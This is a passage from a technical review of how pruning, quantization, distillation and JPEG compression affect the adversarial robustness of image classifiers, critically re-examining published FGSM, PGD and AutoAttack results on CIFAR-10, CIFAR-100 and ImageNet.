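Transfer tests can also make compression look harmless when the attack leaves every network near chance accuracy. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) removed 10% to 50% of the filters from networks trained on clean images, then fine-tuned the pruned networks. They tested these networks with attacks computed on the unpruned versions. The table gives ranges over five pruning levels for the CIFAR-10 networks from which they removed the filters with the smallest Euclidean norm.

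| Network | Clean, unpruned | Clean, pruned | FGSM, unpruned | FGSM, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 79.2% | 80.0–83.7% | 12.0% | 11.1–12.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.3% | 81.3–86.9% | 11.3% | 10.3–12.0% |
| ResNet50 | 78.1% | 70.4–82.0% | 15.4% | 11.9–13.6% |
| VGG19 | 79.6% | 81.1–82.1% | 17.8% | 16.9–18.1% |

Vora and colleagues conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness. But the MobileNet and DenseNet121 accuracies under attack were already close to the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10, so pruning could have removed most of these networks' resistance to small changes to the input without lowering their FGSM accuracy much further.

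The attack used ε = 0.2. The paper does not specify the pixel scale, but if it runs from 0 to 1, this is 51/255, more than six times the usual value. The network used to compute the attack made almost no difference either. The unpruned MobileNet had 12.0% accuracy on FGSM images computed on MobileNet and 12.6% on images computed on ResNet50. A perturbation this large probably damages the images so badly that the choice of source network hardly matters. Transfer efficiency is uninformative here too, because it approaches 1 when both attacks reduce accuracy to near its minimum.

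When Vora and colleagues removed 10% of the filters using a ranking based on the geometric median, accuracy under FGSM attack rose to 21.8% for MobileNet and 24.6% for DenseNet121. When they removed 20%, it fell back to 12.5% and 11.6%. They suggest that the pruning software treats the 10% setting differently, but accuracy did not jump at that setting with the other two rankings.

On CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, pruning appeared to reduce accuracy under FGSM, from 13.2% to between 1.8% and 4.9% for ResNet50 and from 7.9% to between 2.2% and 2.6% for MobileNet, again with filters ranked by Euclidean norm. This is unexpected, because an attack computed on the unpruned network should damage that network most. The paper gives the accuracies of these two unpruned networks to one decimal place and all the others to two, so the two may come from a separate measurement. DenseNet121's accuracy,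 given to two decimal places throughout, stayed between 1.2% and 2.0%.

### Pruning designed to block transfer

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, tried to make the pruned network differ from the original in ways that reduce the transfer of attacks. Their method computes PGD images on the original network and finds the gradient of the loss on those images with respect to each weight. It removes the weights with the largest positive gradients, then fine-tunes the rest.

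The ranking does not quite match its purpose because it ignores the sign of each weight θ. Setting θ to zero changes the loss by about −θ·∂L/∂θ. If the gradient is 3, removing a weight of 0.2 lowers the loss on attacked images by about 0.6, but removing a weight of −0.2, which the method treats the same way, raises it by the same amount.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 architectures at compression rates from 50% to 97%, using 10-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. When they ranked weights across the whole network, accuracy under attacks computed on the uncompressed network stayed close to clean accuracy at every rate. Neither this method nor any conventional one gave enough accuracy to count as a defence against attacks computed on the compressed network itself.

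The transfer result may be too favourable, because O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the attack images from the training set, which the method had also used to choose the weights. They measured clean accuracy on test images, so the small gap between clean and attacked accuracy is not a like-for-like comparison. Random pruning also gave high accuracy under transferred attacks at low compression rates, so part of the protection probably comes from simply changing the weights.

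### Which claims a transfer test supports

PubDef is an example of a defence with high accuracy under transfer attacks but no worst-case robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on attacks from a few public networks, then tested them with 264 maximum-norm attacks, made by running 11 algorithms on 24 public networks. Under the most damaging of these, accuracy was 88.6% on CIFAR-10, 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and about 63% on ImageNet. PGD with the defended network's own gradients reduced accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries, which is not many for someone who owns the device.

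High accuracy under transferred attacks is therefore evidence of robustness only against an attacker who has the stated source networks and no access to the target's weights or predictions. Even that claim requires testing with more than one source network. Sitawarin and colleagues found that undefended networks had 0.0% accuracy on all three datasets under the strongest of the 264 attacks, so a test with one source network and one algorithm could miss a far more damaging attack. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) consider exhaustive testing impractical and recommend using several source networks, some with internal representations similar to the target's and some with very different ones.

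Low accuracy under transfer is stronger evidence than high accuracy, provided the perturbation budget is reasonable, because it shows that an attacker can succeed without the compressed network's weights. To attribute high accuracy to compression, a study also needs to test the same attack images on a separately trained full-size network. If that network resists them equally well, the protection comes from separate training and doesn't require compression.

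## Compression combined with adversarial training

Ordinary networks have little robustness to lose, so compressing adversarially trained networks, which are more robust, is a better test of whether compression reduces, preserves or increases robustness.

### The objective and the order of the steps

An engineer who wants a small, robust network has to solve Mądry and colleagues' min–max problem with a limit on size:

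min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with at most k nonzero weights in θ

Pruning limits the number of nonzero weights, b-bit quantization restricts each weight to 2ᵇ values, and factorization restricts the rank of each weight matrix.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real network. There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100, and judging any one of them means attacking the resulting network. Researchers therefore approximate, and they differ mainly in when they prune. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods that try to preserve robustness while pruning:

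- Fifteen prune a trained network, nearly always an adversarially trained one, and then fine-tune it.
- Six use a short training run to find a promising sparse network, and most of them then train it from scratch on attacked images.
- Five prune during a single adversarial training run, and can restore weights that they removed earlier.

A cheaper option is to compress an ordinarily trained network and use attacked images only for fine-tuning.

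### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, asked whether pruning is necessary at all, since an engineer could simply train a small network on attacked images. Their own method trains and prunes together, using an optimisation technique called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps the weights θ, a sparse copy z, and a running total u of the differences between them. Each round has three steps:

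1. Attack the network with PGD, and update θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images plus a penalty, (ρ/2)·‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ sets the penalty's strength.
2. Replace z with θ + u, and set all but its largest entries to zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose the weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, at most two can be nonzero, and u starts at zero. Then z is (0.9, 0.5, 0), and the third entry of u becomes 0.1. The penalty now pulls the third weight towards −0.1 instead of 0, and the pull strengthens each round until the weight moves. If that weight is important for resisting attacks, training increases it, and it can replace the second weight as one of the two kept.

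The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with whole filters removed, under a PGD attack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The compression rates run from about 75% to 99.6%. Halving the filters in every layer gives the lowest rate, because it leaves about a quarter of the weights.

| Filters in each layer | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training from scratch, clean | Adversarial training from scratch, PGD | Pruned from full size, clean | Pruned from full size, PGD |
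|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.80% | 82.71% | 49.31% | – | – |
| 1/2 | 93.11% | 77.26% | 47.28% | 81.83% | 48.00% |
| 1/4 | 91.93% | 77.35% | 44.99% | 78.85% | 47.19% |
| 1/8 | 87.05% | 71.16% | 42.45% | 71.80% | 42.86% |
| 1/16 | 84.23% | 57.16% | 34.40% | 64.17% | 37.99% |

For these ResNets, pruning beat training from scratch at every size, but by only 0.4 to 3.6 points under PGD. That gap is too small to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a small network trained from scratch cannot be both accurate and robust. The conclusion fits their smallest LeNets better. On CIFAR-10, the smallest LeNet stayed at chance when adversarially trained from scratch, with 10% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, while a pruned network of the same size reached 51.28% and 31.30%. All these accuracies are probably slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used the test images to choose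 which version of each network to report.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy more in smaller networks, by 27 points in the smallest ResNet and 12 points in the full-size one. This supports Mądry and colleagues' argument that a robust decision boundary needs a larger network. Ye and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights at zero than an ordinary one, so fewer of its weights were expendable. Removing individual weights preserved more clean and attacked accuracy than removing filters.

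### Several kinds of compression under one limit

*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to other kinds of compression. Its method, adversarially trained model compression (ATMC), minimises the loss on attacked images under a single constraint that covers pruning, factorization and quantization.

The savings from low-rank factorisation, pruning and quantisation multiply. A 512 × 512 matrix of 32-bit weights takes up 1,048,576 bytes. Two rank-32 factors hold 32,768 weights. Setting half of those to zero and storing the rest in 8 bits each reduces the total to 16,384 bytes, 1/64 of the original size, not counting the record of which weights remain.

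Gui and colleagues report that their method, ATMC, balances size and robustness better than the methods they compared it with. According to *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, they concluded that compression can preserve accuracy and robustness if the objective includes robustness, but that naive compression may reduce robustness. Piras and colleagues' later benchmark covers only pruning methods and does not include ATMC.

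### Learning which weights to keep

Ye and colleagues' method still removes the smallest weights at the end, although training has by then shrunk the ones it can do without. HYDRA, which Sehwag, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead learns a separate score for each weight. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the full network on attacked images, then freeze its weights.
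2. Give each weight a score proportional to its absolute value.
3. Keep the weights with the highest scores, set the others to zero, and compute PGD images and their loss on this pruned network.
4. Update the scores to reduce that loss. Keeping or dropping a weight is an all-or-nothing step with no useful derivative, so HYDRA uses a straight-through estimator here.
5. Repeat the previous two steps, then discard the weights with the lowest scores and fine-tune the others on attacked images.

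With the straight-through estimator, the gradient for a score is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Suppose a layer can keep two of its three weights, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. Their scores start at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so the third weight is pruned. If the loss gradients are −0.1 for the second weight and −2 for the third, their score gradients are 0.04 and −0.6. An update with a step size of 0.2 lowers the second score to 0.392 and raises the third to 0.42, so the layer now keeps the third weight instead of the second, even though its magnitude is smaller.

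HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, a 2023 method by Zhao and Wressnegger, learns both the scores and how much to remove from each layer.

### The methods under AutoAttack

Of the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues surveyed, only nine had published AutoAttack results. Most had been tested mainly with PGD, and several also with FGSM. Piras and colleagues used the available code to prune 168 networks, then tested them with AutoAttack at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruned by removing individual weights.

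| Method | Unpruned, clean | Unpruned, AutoAttack | 90% removed, clean | 90% removed, AutoAttack | 99% removed, clean | 99% removed, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 79.06% | 44.42% | 80.54% | 43.68% | 71.17% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% | 46.92% | 76.74% | 43.34% | 72.21% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 81.30% | 49.48% | 83.38% | 45.40% | 83.11% | 45.50% |
| PwoA | 81.30% | 49.48% | 83.29% | 45.35% | 76.33% | 28.95% |
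| FlyingBird | – | – | 80.69% | 46.49% | 75.40% | 42.02% |

FlyingBird prunes during training, so it has no unpruned network for comparison. PwoA uses distillation. HYDRA originally used extra training images, but Piras and colleagues retrained it without them to make the comparison fair.

The original papers reported PGD accuracies 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's AutoAttack accuracies at the same or similar compression rates. Retraining may explain part of the difference, but PGD is also a weaker attack than AutoAttack. For example, Ye and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 47% accuracy under PGD with 93.75% of its weights removed, compared with 43.68% under AutoAttack in the benchmark with only 90% removed.

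HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods to keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack at a compression rate of 99%. Piras and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of a separate rate for each layer. To test this, they pruned the smallest weights at the same rate in every layer, which gave 39.69% accuracy at a compression rate of 90% and 30.04% at 99%. LAMP, a simple formula that sets a rate for each layer, raised these to 42.19% and 36.98%, within two points of HYDRA. Choosing a rate for each layer can therefore bring most of the benefit of learned scores with almost no extra computation.

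The ranking also depends on the attack budget. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird against those of around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

Filter pruning usually preserved less accuracy. TwinRep, which trains each weight as a product of two numbers, was an exception. When filter pruning removed 90% of the network, TwinRep had 78.41% clean accuracy and 44.30% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.53% and 37.30% for Ye and colleagues' method.

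### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation can also transfer robustness from a large network to a small one. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019). At a softmax temperature of 1, the student's loss is

(1 − α) · L(S(x), y) + α · D(S(x + δ), R(x))

S is the student's output probabilities and R is those of an adversarially trained teacher. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match, and α balances the two terms. PGD finds the change δ that most harms the student's predictions. The student therefore learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Ordinary distillation compares the two networks on the same clean image, so it does not directly train the student to resist attacks. Defensive distillation also lacked a robust teacher.

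Goldblum and colleagues found that their student networks were more robust than adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. They also found that a student could inherit much of its teacher's robustness from clean images alone.

PwoA, a pruning method from 2022, relies on this kind of inheritance. It prunes an adversarially trained network, then restores it by distillation instead of training on new attacked images. In the benchmark, PwoA and HARP started from the same network and had almost the same AutoAttack accuracy at a compression rate of 90%. At 99%, PwoA's accuracy fell to 28.95%, while HARP, which fine-tunes on attacked images, had 45.50%. Distillation without attacked images therefore seems adequate for moderate pruning but not for extreme pruning, although the two methods also differ in how they choose which weights to prune.

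### Using attacked images only for fine-tuning

Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested how little adversarial training a compressed network needs. They pruned filters or rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, then fine-tuned for three epochs on clean or attacked images. The table gives ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by its accuracy under 20-step PGD with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

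| Training before compression | Compression | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean images | Fine-tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pruned | 86.68% / 0.00% | 89.74% / 0.00% | 81.98% / 56.99% |
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 88.23% / 0.09% | 90.75% / 0.01% | 84.21% / 60.03% |
| Adversarial | Pruned | 74.95% / 35.31% | 89.31% / 3.26% | 83.18% / 57.13% |
| Adversarial | 8-bit | 85.64% / 58.08% | 90.75% / 3.98% | 84.31% / 57.23% |

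The uncompressed, adversarially trained network had 85.72% clean accuracy and 57.22% under PGD. Rounding it to 8 bits made almost no difference, but three epochs of fine-tuning on clean images then reduced its accuracy under PGD to 3.98%. Fine-tuning in the usual way after compression can therefore undo nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training, and the rise in clean accuracy would make the result look like an improvement.

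Fine-tuning on attacked images brought all four compressed networks to about the same attacked accuracy as full adversarial training. That accuracy looks too high, however, because Mądry and colleagues' much wider network reached only 45.8% under 20-step PGD at the same stated perturbation budget. The attack here may have been weaker than described.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also tested larger networks with the two PGD attacks from AutoAttack, again at 8/255. These tests included CIFAR-100, but the figures for what appear to be the same wide ResNets differ between the main text and the appendix.

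| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 | Main text, clean | Main text, attacked | Appendix, clean | Appendix, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, uncompressed | 55.11% | 3.09% | 29.78% | 2.00% |
| 8-bit, fine-tuned on attacked images | 49.46% | 4.09% | 33.78% | 2.78% |
| 80% pruned, fine-tuned on attacked images | 38.57% | 11.88% | 23.16% | 4.98% |

In both versions, the pruned network has the highest attacked accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy. This is weak evidence that pruning helps, because the comparison network was barely robust. Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial training was inadequate on CIFAR-100. By comparison, the uncompressed WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench has 42.67% accuracy under the full AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

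The Fashion-MNIST experiments include a fairer comparison. A small network, trained normally and then fine-tuned on attacked images without compression, had 77.53% accuracy under PGD. The pruned version had 76.74% and the 8-bit version 79.43%, so almost all the robustness came from the fine-tuning. A factorized version with half the parameters had 75.40%.

The main benefit of this approach is shorter training time. On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took about 118 minutes, while adversarial fine-tuning took about 14, or an estimated 10 for a compressed network. The fine-tuning times apparently exclude the initial ordinary training, so the approach saves the most time for someone who already has a trained network.

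### Stabilising the choice of weights

Learned scores can be unstable near the cut-off. If two weights have scores of 0.501 and 0.499 and only one can stay, a tiny update can reverse the choice. S2AP, an addition to HYDRA and HARP by Piras, Zhao and colleagues, searches for scores that still work after small changes. At each update, it shifts the scores in a direction that raises the loss on attacked images, within a limit set for each layer. It then computes the gradient at the shifted scores, updates the scores with it, and removes the shift.

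The table compares HARP with and without S2AP under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Compression rate | HARP, clean | HARP, AutoAttack | With S2AP, clean | With S2AP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% (unpruned) | 81.55% | 49.36% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 81.26% | 48.86% | 81.36% | 50.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 81.62% | 49.47% | 82.10% | 50.34% |
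| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 82.88% | 48.29% | 82.68% | 49.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 80.72% | 42.24% | 81.46% | 42.98% |
| ImageNet | 0% (unpruned) | 60.25% | 36.82% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 80% | 61.48% | 33.01% | 62.42% | 34.60% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 54.93% | 24.05% | 55.00% | 25.61% |
| ImageNet | 95% | 40.74% | 21.12% | 43.85% | 22.07% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 28.65% | 12.92% | 34.18% | 15.75% |

The paper gives a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 for every test. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255, and an attacked accuracy of 36.82% would be surprisingly high for a ResNet-50 at 8/255, so the ImageNet figures may be for 4/255 instead.

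S2AP gained about a point on CIFAR-10 and one to three points on ImageNet. But Piras, Zhao and colleagues also shifted the weights during fine-tuning, in the same way as the scores, so better scores may not explain the whole gain. Before fine-tuning, S2AP's effect on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.9, about the size of the variation between runs. A VGG-16 with 99% of its weights removed gained 12 points before fine-tuning, but less than one point remained afterwards, so fine-tuning can evidently make up for most of the harm done by removing the wrong weights. S2AP also increased the ResNet-18's pruning time from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

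ImageNet networks tolerated much less pruning. At 90% compression, HARP lost nearly 13 points of attacked accuracy on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. Part of the loss may come from shorter fine-tuning, which lasted 25 epochs on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10.

### What adversarial training and compression each contribute

Piras, Zhao and colleagues also used HARP to prune ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Those networks had 94.70% clean accuracy at a compression rate of 80% and 92.27% at 99%. The adversarially trained versions had 81.26% and 80.72% at the same rates. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 or 13 points, while raising the compression rate from 80% to 99% lowered it by 2.4 points with ordinary training and 0.5 with adversarial training.

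Adversarial training provided almost all the robustness, raising the unpruned ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from about zero to 49.36%. Pruning with HARP raised that accuracy by 0.1 percentage points at 90% compression and lowered it by 7.1 points at 99%.

The pruned network had 120 more epochs of pruning and fine-tuning than the unpruned one, so even the small rise is not evidence that pruning helps. The same applies to the 50.34% with S2AP, where the pruned network also had modified fine-tuning that the unpruned one did not. To attribute any gain to compression, researchers would have to give the uncompressed network the same extra training.

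When adversarial training has worked properly, FGSM measures the effect of pruning about as well as PGD does. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* reports results for a small convolutional network on MNIST with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3. With 80% of the weights removed, accuracy fell from 94.06% to 92.19% under FGSM and from 91.17% to 89.59% under PGD, while clean accuracy stayed at 98.3%. FGSM overstated robustness by about 3 points both before and after pruning.

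Small differences between pruning methods are hard to interpret, because training also affects the results. The 2024 benchmark and the S2AP paper both used HARP to remove 90% of the weights from a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, starting from networks with almost identical AutoAttack accuracy. After pruning, AutoAttack accuracy was 45.40% in the benchmark and 49.47% in the S2AP paper. That difference is larger than the one between HARP and HYDRA in either study at that compression rate.

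## Reporting and comparing results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The two HARP results at least shared a dataset, architecture, compression rate and attack. FGSM figures from different compression studies usually have much less in common.

### Norms, scales and images

A perturbation budget needs both a norm and a scale. Most papers use FGSM with a maximum-norm limit, but some use the same name for a Euclidean version, and Schotthöfer and colleagues' ℓ2-FGSM does not fix the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The scale causes more trouble. Software usually rescales pixel values before the network receives them, and if an attack perturbs the rescaled values, its budget is on the new scale. The table shows four possible meanings of "ε = 0.03".

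| Scale of the pixel values | Largest change allowed by ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 7.7/255 |
| From −1 to 1 | 3.8/255 |
| From 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 1.9/255 |
| From 0 to 255 | 0.03/255 |

Rounding matters far less. RobustBench notes that several CIFAR-10 entries used 0.031 instead of 8/255, but 0.031 is about 7.9/255.

An attack with the same ε can have a larger effect if it is applied after an image is enlarged rather than before. Suppose a CIFAR image is enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 by copying each pixel value into a 7 × 7 block, and a linear classifier gives 25 of the 49 copies a weight of 0.01 and the other 24 a weight of −0.01. Changing the original pixel by ε changes all 49 copies equally and shifts the score by 0.01ε, whereas an attacker who changes the enlarged image can choose a direction for each copy and shift the score by 0.49ε.

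Studies also differ in whether they calculate attacked accuracy over all images or only over those the network classified correctly before the attack. The instructions for RobustBench include a trial run on 50 CIFAR-10 images at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The network classified 46 of them correctly, and an attack from AutoAttack then changed the predicted label of 19. The remaining 27 are 54% of all the images but 59% of those the network first got right. The difference grows as clean accuracy falls. A network with 50% clean accuracy that still classifies 20% of all images correctly under attack would score 40% on the images it first got right.

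### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy p on n images has a 95% sampling error of about

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Lin and colleagues' ordinary Wide ResNet has an accuracy of 39% under FGSM. The margin of error on that figure is about 1 point either way with 10,000 test images, 3 points with 1,000 and 14 points with 50. Researchers often attack only 1,000 images because strong attacks are slow, and at that size a gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

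When two networks are tested on the same images, their accuracies can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 10,000 attacked images, only the original network is right on 300 and only the compressed one is right on 200. The original network is then 1 percentage point more accurate, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the difference is probably real for this pair of networks. Papers rarely report how often the networks disagree, so readers usually cannot do this calculation.

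Sampling error also leaves out variation between training runs. Retraining from different random starting weights can change attacked accuracy by as much as a compression method does, and a larger test set does not reduce this variation.

### Points lost and share kept

Compression often changes clean accuracy, so researchers look for a single number that allows for the starting point. Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, borrow the term "strain" from mechanics for the share of accuracy that an attack removes:

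strain = (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) / clean accuracy

On ImageNet, FGSM with ε = 2 lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.00% to 12.82%, and a binarized version's from 49.10% to 7.57%. Binarization helped if robustness is measured by percentage points lost (41.5 for the binarized network against 56.2 for the original), but did harm if it is measured by the share of clean accuracy kept (15% against 19%).

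Comparing networks by the percentage points they lose under attack favours those with low clean accuracy, because a network that starts at 49% cannot lose 56 points. Dividing attacked accuracy by clean accuracy corrects for this, but the ratio does not show how often the network is right. A network that falls from 90% to 40% keeps a smaller share of its accuracy than one that falls from 40% to 20%, yet it is right twice as often under attack.

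Both measures, the points lost under attack and the share of clean accuracy kept, can also get worse when clean accuracy improves. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the top network has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% under the strongest attack tried, at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, has 83.08% and 41.80%. It is nearly 8 points better on clean images and almost as accurate under attack, yet it loses more points (41.3 against 32.6) and keeps a smaller share (50% against 57%). Readers can calculate either measure from the two accuracies, but can't recover the accuracies from either measure alone.

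### Distilled, pruned and binarized networks under one protocol

Testing several kinds of compression in the same way within one study avoids most of these problems. Vemparala and colleagues compared distilled, pruned and binarized versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and pruned and binarized versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They used a pruning rate of 50% throughout. For binarization they used XNOR-Net, which multiplies binary convolutions by a scaling factor, and ABC-Net, which approximates a full-precision convolution with a sum of binary ones. None of the CIFAR-10 networks had adversarial training. The distilled networks were the same size as the ordinary ones, so their results show the effect of the training method, not of a reduction in size.

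On CIFAR-10, the distilled networks resisted FGSM better than the other compressed networks as the perturbation budget grew. Vemparala and colleagues attribute this to distilling at a temperature of 30 and computing the attack at a temperature of 1, which saturates the gradients, as in defensive distillation. A Carlini–Wagner attack, which does not use the cross-entropy loss, broke the distilled networks within a few iterations. It broke the other networks almost as fast, so it does not show that distillation made networks more vulnerable.

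Under PGD with ε = 2 and a step size of 0.5, the ordinary and pruned ResNet-56s fell to chance accuracy (10%) within 10 steps. The distilled ResNet-56 took 40 steps to reach chance, and the ABC-Nets took 20 to 40. The XNOR-Net version settled at about 14%. Under FGSM, XNOR-Net was the most robust network up to ε = 4 but one of the two least robust at larger values, so a study that tested only one ε could have reported either result.

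Exact figures are available for ImageNet. ABC-Net 1 uses one binary set each for weights and activations, and ABC-Net 3 uses three of each. GenAttack uses no gradients. It keeps a population of altered images and combines the most successful ones, here for 1,000 generations.

| Network | Clean | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 0.5, 2 steps | PGD, ε = 0.5, 5 steps | GenAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
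| ResNet-50 | 75.43% | 22.18% | 12.08% | 3.35% | 0.27% | 3.06% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.00% | 12.82% | 5.19% | 1.33% | 0.01% | 1.34% |
| ResNet-18, channels pruned | 67.62% | 11.18% | 3.99% | 1.40% | 0.02% | 1.22% |
| ResNet-18, XNOR-Net | 49.10% | 7.57% | 2.19% | 5.67% | 0.78% | 12.68% |
| ResNet-18, ABC-Net 1 | 51.07% | 9.11% | 2.30% | 7.60% | 0.82% | 16.89% |
| ResNet-18, ABC-Net 3 | 59.83% | 11.33% | 2.65% | 8.31% | 0.66% | 25.58% |

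The ordinary ResNet-18 is more accurate than all its compressed versions under FGSM, but less accurate than the binarized versions under PGD and GenAttack. Vemparala and colleagues conclude that binarized networks are resilient, but two results in the table cast doubt on this. The binarized versions' lead under PGD shrank from about 7 points to less than 1 when the attack took five steps instead of two. GenAttack also made almost no progress against ABC-Net 3, whose accuracy was 26.00% after 200 generations and 25.58% after 1,000. If both attacks use the same scale for ε, the FGSM result shows that ABC-Net 3's worst-case accuracy at ε = 8 is at most about 2.65%, which is about 23 points below its accuracy under GenAttack.

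Readers cannot confidently compare the PGD columns with the FGSM columns. FGSM's ε = 2 presumably means two brightness levels. If PGD's ε = 0.5 means half a level, then PGD lowered accuracy far more than FGSM with a quarter of the budget. But an 8-bit image cannot store half a level, so the two attacks may have used different scales.

### A comparison that rests on about 50 images

*Exploring Novel Perspectives on Model Compression Techniques and Their Impact* (2025), a preprint without peer review, compares pruning, quantization and distillation at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. It could have been a useful successor to *BreakingBED* because most of its networks come from methods that include adversarial training, but it gives no FGSM results or clean accuracies and does not name the dataset. The table shows some of its figures for PGD and AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

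| Network | Compression | PGD | AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoPGD, score-difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 44% | 42% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | Pruned 12-fold with Ye and colleagues' method | 42% | 38% | 32% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% pruned with HYDRA | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarially robust distillation | 44% | 38% | 32% |
| WideResNet | 1-bit weights and activations | 56% | – | – |

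Every accuracy for a pruned or distilled network is an even whole number, which is consistent with a test set of 50 images. If the test set was that small, the sampling error is up to 14 points either way, and the 4-point difference between the uncompressed and pruned ResNet-18s in the last column amounts to two images.

The preprint reports a "marked increment in adversarial robustness" at HYDRA's higher compression rates, but PGD accuracy was only 4% at the lowest rate and 8% at the highest, again a difference of two images. The preprint also mislabels the rates as 90×, 95× and 99×. The networks have 1,222,839, 611,419 and 122,283 parameters, which fits only if the labels are percentages of parameters removed, equivalent to compression factors of 10, 20 and 100. In Piras and colleagues' benchmark, a ResNet-18 with 99% of its weights removed by HYDRA had 38.80% accuracy under AutoAttack,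 so something probably went wrong with the preprint's networks.

The preprint calls quantization the most effective technique, based on 56% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under a Carlini–Wagner attack. It did not test the quantized network against either version of AutoPGD. Its explanation, that rounding disrupts the attacker's gradient calculations, describes gradient masking. The method comes from Bernhard and colleagues, and most of the apparent robustness of their own 1-bit network came from masking.

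### Attacks before and after JPEG

When a study compresses the images instead of the network, the order of attack and compression can reverse its conclusions.

JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of patterns from smooth to finely detailed, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x before compression C, the classifier receives C(x + δ), and the rounding may erase part of δ. This is the case when an attacker uploads a photograph to a service that compresses it. If the attacker instead adds a perturbation η after compression, the classifier receives C(x) + η, and the compression does not affect η. This requires access to the image after compression.

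Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested compression both before and after the attack. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with 79.26% clean accuracy had 23.38% accuracy under FGSM alone, 45.86% when JPEG followed FGSM, and 8.46% when FGSM followed JPEG. They conclude that compression brings an image closer to the decision boundary, which makes a later attack easier.

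The uncompressed rows of their tables are useful in their own right, because they put FGSM beside stronger attacks on all three benchmarks.

| Dataset and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.98% | 18.72% | 0.00% | 1.32% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 80.93% | 17.47% | 0.12% | 5.61% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.10% | 52.46% | 9.67% | 3.82% |

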